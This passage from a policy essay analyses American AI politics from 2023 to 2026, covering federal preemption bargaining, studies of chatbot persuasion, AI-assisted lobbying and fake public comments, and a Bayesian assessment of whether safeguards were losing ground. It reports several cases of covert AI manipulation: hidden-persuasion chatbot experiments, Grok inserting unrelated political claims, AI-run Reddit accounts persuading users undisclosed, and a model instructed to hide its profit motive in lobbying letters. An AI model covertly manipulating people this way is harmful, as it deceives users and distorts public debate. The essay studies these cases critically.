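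The most likely deal would therefore revive preemption in exchange for larger concessions. Trump might accept compulsory audits and emergency orders if Congress also overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Such a law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced, but its safeguards could become outdated if it barred states from improving on them and Congress failed to update it. An expiry date like June's, or a rule allowing states to enforce stricter standards, would reduce that risk.

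Democrats could also add safeguards to a bill that the president needs, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025. A president who dislikes an audit requirement might hesitate to veto the whole defence budget over it. The tactic worked badly for preemption because members of the majority party defected. Some Democrats could defect too, particularly those who accepted money from Leading the Future or represent districts that depend on technology companies.

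Investors seem to expect the new Congress to matter. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) linked the fall to the election result and described a federal standard as possible. A fall that large could also make legislators more cautious, because many voters' pensions depend on the same companies and lobbyists can present any strict bill as a threat to those pensions.

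Committee chairs don't need the president to call executives to testify, subpoena incident reports or ask whether the auditors hired under the accord found anything. Congress has shown some willingness to do this. In early December, members of both parties harshly questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China. Hearings could reveal what companies have kept from the public and make the next vote harder to avoid, but they can't stop a model's release.

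The biggest weakness of even the strongest bill, SAFE, is delay. It would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Trump signed it in June 2027, government evaluators might begin testing models around the end of 2028. If he vetoed it and his successor signed it in March 2029, testing would start in the autumn of 2030, about when the Cruz–Blackburn moratorium would have run out.

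## Do fights with today's AI companies predict fights with actors strengthened by advanced AI?

The fights of 2023 to 2026 are decent evidence about the next few years of American AI politics but weak evidence about anything later. The closing-window argument concerns people and organisations that AI itself makes powerful, but the companies that fought over SB 1047, the moratorium and the midterms mostly relied on investors' money, hired lobbyists and paid advertising. The response to data centres, a new issue, was also to use more people. Neenan reports that the number of federal lobbyists who mentioned data centres in their filings rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025. Technology companies and utilities also courted state utility commissioners in private, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How utility and tech firms ‘educate’ regulators with big donations, secret retreats* (2026).

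Advanced AI could change these fights by making persuasion cheaper, automating lobbying, making governments dependent on AI companies, and reducing the need for workers, whose labour and taxes now give them bargaining power. By late 2026 there was good experimental evidence on persuasion, patchy evidence on automated lobbying, and very little on government dependence or the reduced need for workers.

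### Persuasion by chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, the researchers used 19 language models to argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after chatting, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out disagreeing. A month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

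Choices between candidates are harder to shift. In an experiment described in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which was still roughly four times the average effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real campaign is unclear.

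The closing-window argument depends partly on who can use AI's ability to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute would add only about 1.6 points of persuasion, less than the 3.5-point gap between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. They also trained a system to pick the most persuasive of several replies, which made a small open model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A campaign group with little money could therefore have a very persuasive chatbot too, which weakens the case that AI persuasion will mainly strengthen the biggest developers.

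Millions of people already talk to those developers' chatbots every day, an advantage that campaign groups lack. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A more careful company could instruct its chatbot to influence users in ways that are harder to notice.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by building their own chatbot. They recruited registered voters in three states and randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups after four weeks of ordinary use. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some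 of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point, not distinguishable from zero | 21 percentage points |

Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against a person's party cut its persuasive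 effect by 28%.

This is the best evidence against the fear that AI companies can quietly change the public's mind. But Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. A company could train a model to persuade, or tilt its answers slightly on hundreds of subjects, although tilting that many would give outside auditors more chances to notice. People may also start asking chatbots about politics more often than they did in one week of September 2026, when only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting.

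Covert persuasion can also take place where people already argue about politics. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months in r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit. The system inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts and tailored its replies. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended. Persuasion is unusually easy in a forum for people who want their views challenged, but the case shows that AI accounts can get chances to persuade people that an ordinary chatbot rarely gets.

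Getting supporters to act may be more useful to a lobby than converting opponents. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average and raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot and doubt that a campaign could easily get the same attention from strangers. If one could, a company could prompt thousands of sincere letters to a legislator without changing public opinion. Supporters of safeguards could do the same and would have more sympathisers to draw on, because far more Americans want additional AI regulation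 than want less.

AI also makes it easier to fake what a candidate has said. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a video that used an AI clone of Harris's voice, and he later called the video satire. California passed three laws on AI-altered election material that year, but legal challenges have blocked two of them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Free speech law may therefore limit safeguards on using AI in politics more than the companies' money does.

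### Automated lobbying

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay 2023) reports an early test of AI lobbying. Nay asked an OpenAI model whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. It was right 75.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering no. The model also drafted letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for a drug company supported a bill to let Medicare negotiate drug prices, which was not in the company's interest. The letters improved after Nay told the model to seek profit and hide that motive.

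Current models can do this work far better, so the bottleneck is now access to legislators rather than writing. Legislators have limited time for meetings, and if every group can produce an excellent briefing, the donor or former colleague who can deliver one in person may gain an even bigger advantage. Nay hoped that cheaper lobbying would help nonprofits and ordinary citizens. An experiment in *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) provides some support for this. AI help made public comments easier to write at every level of education and improved their quality ratings, but it did not improve people's understanding of the policy.

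The same tools can fake public opinion. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Matt Klink, a consultant, had hired CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the gas utility's parent company. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages.

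Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, according to a Los Angeles Times article that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI to write the emails in this campaign. Five replies are far too few to show what share of the emails were fake. The case is better evidence that a small agency can't verify a flood of comments than that AI changed its decision.

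Two federal proceedings showed little sign of a similar flood. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from them through an AI detector, which flagged two as entirely AI-written. (Claude wrote the institute's article about the study.) The proceedings mainly attracted companies and trade groups, which had little reason to fake a large public response. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found mass comment campaigns had little measurable influence on final federal rules. Local boards that normally get fewer than ten comments on an agenda item are easier targets.

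California's legislature responded quickly with SB 1159, which excludes AI systems from the "persons" who have a right to request records or comment on government decisions. It passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026), and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Local governments supported it, while two civil liberties groups objected that it would hinder real people and do little about fraud. This is a small example of lawmakers reacting to a new political tool before it had done much damage, but the law doesn't threaten any large company's business.

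The industry's opponents can also use AI. In June 2026 OpenAI said that accounts linked to China had used ChatGPT to write posts about data centres raising Americans' electricity costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in connecting opposition to data centres with a foreign government, and the large local majorities against them suggest that most of the opposition was domestic.

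### When governments need AI companies more than workers

Dependence could change politics much more than persuasion could. The record contains only mild examples of dependence, such as Newsom's worry about California losing its lead in AI and the fall in technology shares after the midterms.

A hypothetical state budget shows why it matters how much a state depends on AI companies. If the companies, their employees and their investors provide 5% of the state's revenue and all leave, the state can replace the money by raising other taxes by about 5%. If they provide 40%, other taxes would have to rise by two-thirds. A governor can defy a company's threat to leave in the first case but probably not in the second, where officials might drop a bill that the companies oppose before any company has to threaten publicly to leave.

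Military dependence on AI could create a similar problem with less money involved. If the armed forces relied on one developer's model to find cyberattacks, a commerce secretary who wanted to suspend that model would have to weigh the danger it posed against the loss of that protection. Researchers could measure this dependence partly by how many suppliers could replace the model and how long a switch would take. Contract spending alone would be a poor measure, since a cheap system can be very hard to replace.

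In 2026 the companies still needed the government at least as much as it needed them, since they depended on its contracts and permits. The federal government also still got most of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, so it was far from the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which a government can do without most of its people.

If software becomes able to do workers' jobs, they will not lose all their influence at once. Their strikes would have little force, but elected officials would still have to win their votes. The worry is what would protect the right to vote once neither employers nor the state need voters for anything else. Fights over state transparency laws cannot test whether that right would hold.

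### What a few linked fights can prove

These episodes support only modest conclusions, even about the period they cover, because they are few and all come from one country with many veto points and unlimited super PAC spending. In a parliamentary system, a government with a secure majority could pass a strict law quickly, and its successor could repeal it just as quickly.

The episodes are also a biased sample because they are famous. They leave out the bills that legislators were too cautious to introduce, and if Culpepper is right about quiet politics, a list of well-known fights will overstate how often business loses. A fairer sample would include every state AI bill introduced since 2023 and record how strict each was when introduced and when passed, along with each company's position on it.

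Most of the outcomes also affected one another. The veto of SB 1047 led to SB 53, which in turn shaped New York's law, and the coalition that beat the moratorium was ready for the defence bill. The same public mood contributed to both the industry's poor results in the midterms and the stricter federal bills of late 2026.

Supporters of safeguards won their clearest victories when defending existing law, which is easier than passing new law. The moratorium's defeat shows that they could block a proposal at one veto point, but it is weaker evidence that they could get a strict new law past every veto point.

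The argument also concerns whether blocking power was growing faster than enacting power, and a trend is hard to see without repeated contests. SB 1047 and SB 53 come closest to a repeated contest, because Wiener sponsored both in the same state under the same governor. The governor vetoed the first and signed the second, but the bills differed, so it is impossible to tell how much Wiener's leverage had changed.

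### A worked example

We can use Bayes' rule to see how much these problems matter. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether the political window was closing from 2023 to 2026, because opponents' power to block safeguards grew faster than supporters' power to enact them, or stayed open. For each episode, this person estimates how likely it was if the window was closing and how likely it was if the window was open, then divides the first estimate by the second. The resulting likelihood ratio is above 1 if the episode favours the closing window and below 1 if it favours the open one.

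All the ratios below are illustrative judgements, not measurements. For example, the 0.5 for preemption could mean that the two defeats had a 30% chance in a closing window and a 60% chance in an open one.

| Episode | Illustrative ratio | Reason | Running odds of a closing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto | 1.5 | One governor stopped a popular bill, though mostly with older forms of influence behind him | 1.5 to 1 |
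| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 1.25 | Both passed, but only after losing their strictest parts | 1.88 to 1 |
| Two failed preemption attempts in 2025 | 0.5 | The industry lost twice with the president on its side | 0.94 to 1 |
| Executive orders | 1 | Frontier laws survived, but Utah's bill failed | 0.94 to 1 |
| AI super PACs in 2026 | 0.67 | Both sides had money, and the threat looked weaker by November | 0.63 to 1 |
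| Data centre votes | 0.8 | Strong opposition, but on a different subject | 0.50 to 1 |
| Federal bills of late 2026 | 0.8 | Stricter proposals, but no new law | 0.40 to 1 |

Multiplying the seven ratios gives odds of 0.4 to 1, so the probability that the window was closing falls from 50% to 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%. This seemingly substantial update assumes that the episodes are seven independent pieces of evidence.

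A rough correction raises the combined ratio to the power 1 ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of episodes and r is the average correlation between them. With seven episodes and a correlation of 0.5, the power is 1 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.5), or one quarter. The fourth root of 0.4 is about 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%. The correction therefore removes nearly three-quarters of the update. The formula is exact only for certain kinds of statistical measurement, and nobody knows the real correlation between political events, but any plausible value shrinks the update considerably.

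The answer is also sensitive to single judgements. Using a ratio of 2.5 instead of 1.25 for the weakening of the state laws would give 44%, even without correcting for dependence.

The result is weaker still when applied to a later period. After the correction, the chance that the window was open is 56%. Suppose there is an even chance that politics will still work in roughly the same way once AI has made some actors much stronger, and that otherwise this record is no guide. After considering all seven episodes from these three years, an observer who started at 50% would then put the chance of an open window in that later period at 53%, halfway between 50% and 56%.

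### How much reassurance to take

The case for optimism is stronger than this arithmetic suggests. The companies had enormous wealth, a sympathetic president and a Congress led by his party, and they still could not get state laws overridden. If money easily bought blocking power, some sign of it should have appeared as the companies grew. Their new political tools also seem to favor them less than many people feared, because opponents can use the same tools and hidden persuasion worked badly when researchers tried it.

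These fights may also have changed the conditions for later ones. They left behind New York's new office, the coalition against preemption and the local data centre campaigns. On this view, the fights matter less as a basis for prediction than for the institutions and habits they created, which future opponents would have to overcome.

The sceptic replies that all these defences depend on people whom companies and governments still need. If the window closes only after AI has removed that need, both views predict the same events for 2023 to 2026. Every likelihood ratio in the table should then be 1, and the record should not change anyone's mind about the later danger. Even a long run of industry defeats would be compatible with a sudden loss of leverage afterwards.

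The sceptic seems right about a world in which AI does most of the work, but the optimist has the better case for the next election or two, when the same kinds of voters, donors and veto points as today will decide what passes. It is unclear how long that period will last. Institutions built now would help afterwards only if they could still act when officials no longer needed public support. Powers that work automatically, such as a mandatory annual audit, may therefore last longer than powers that someone has to choose to use.
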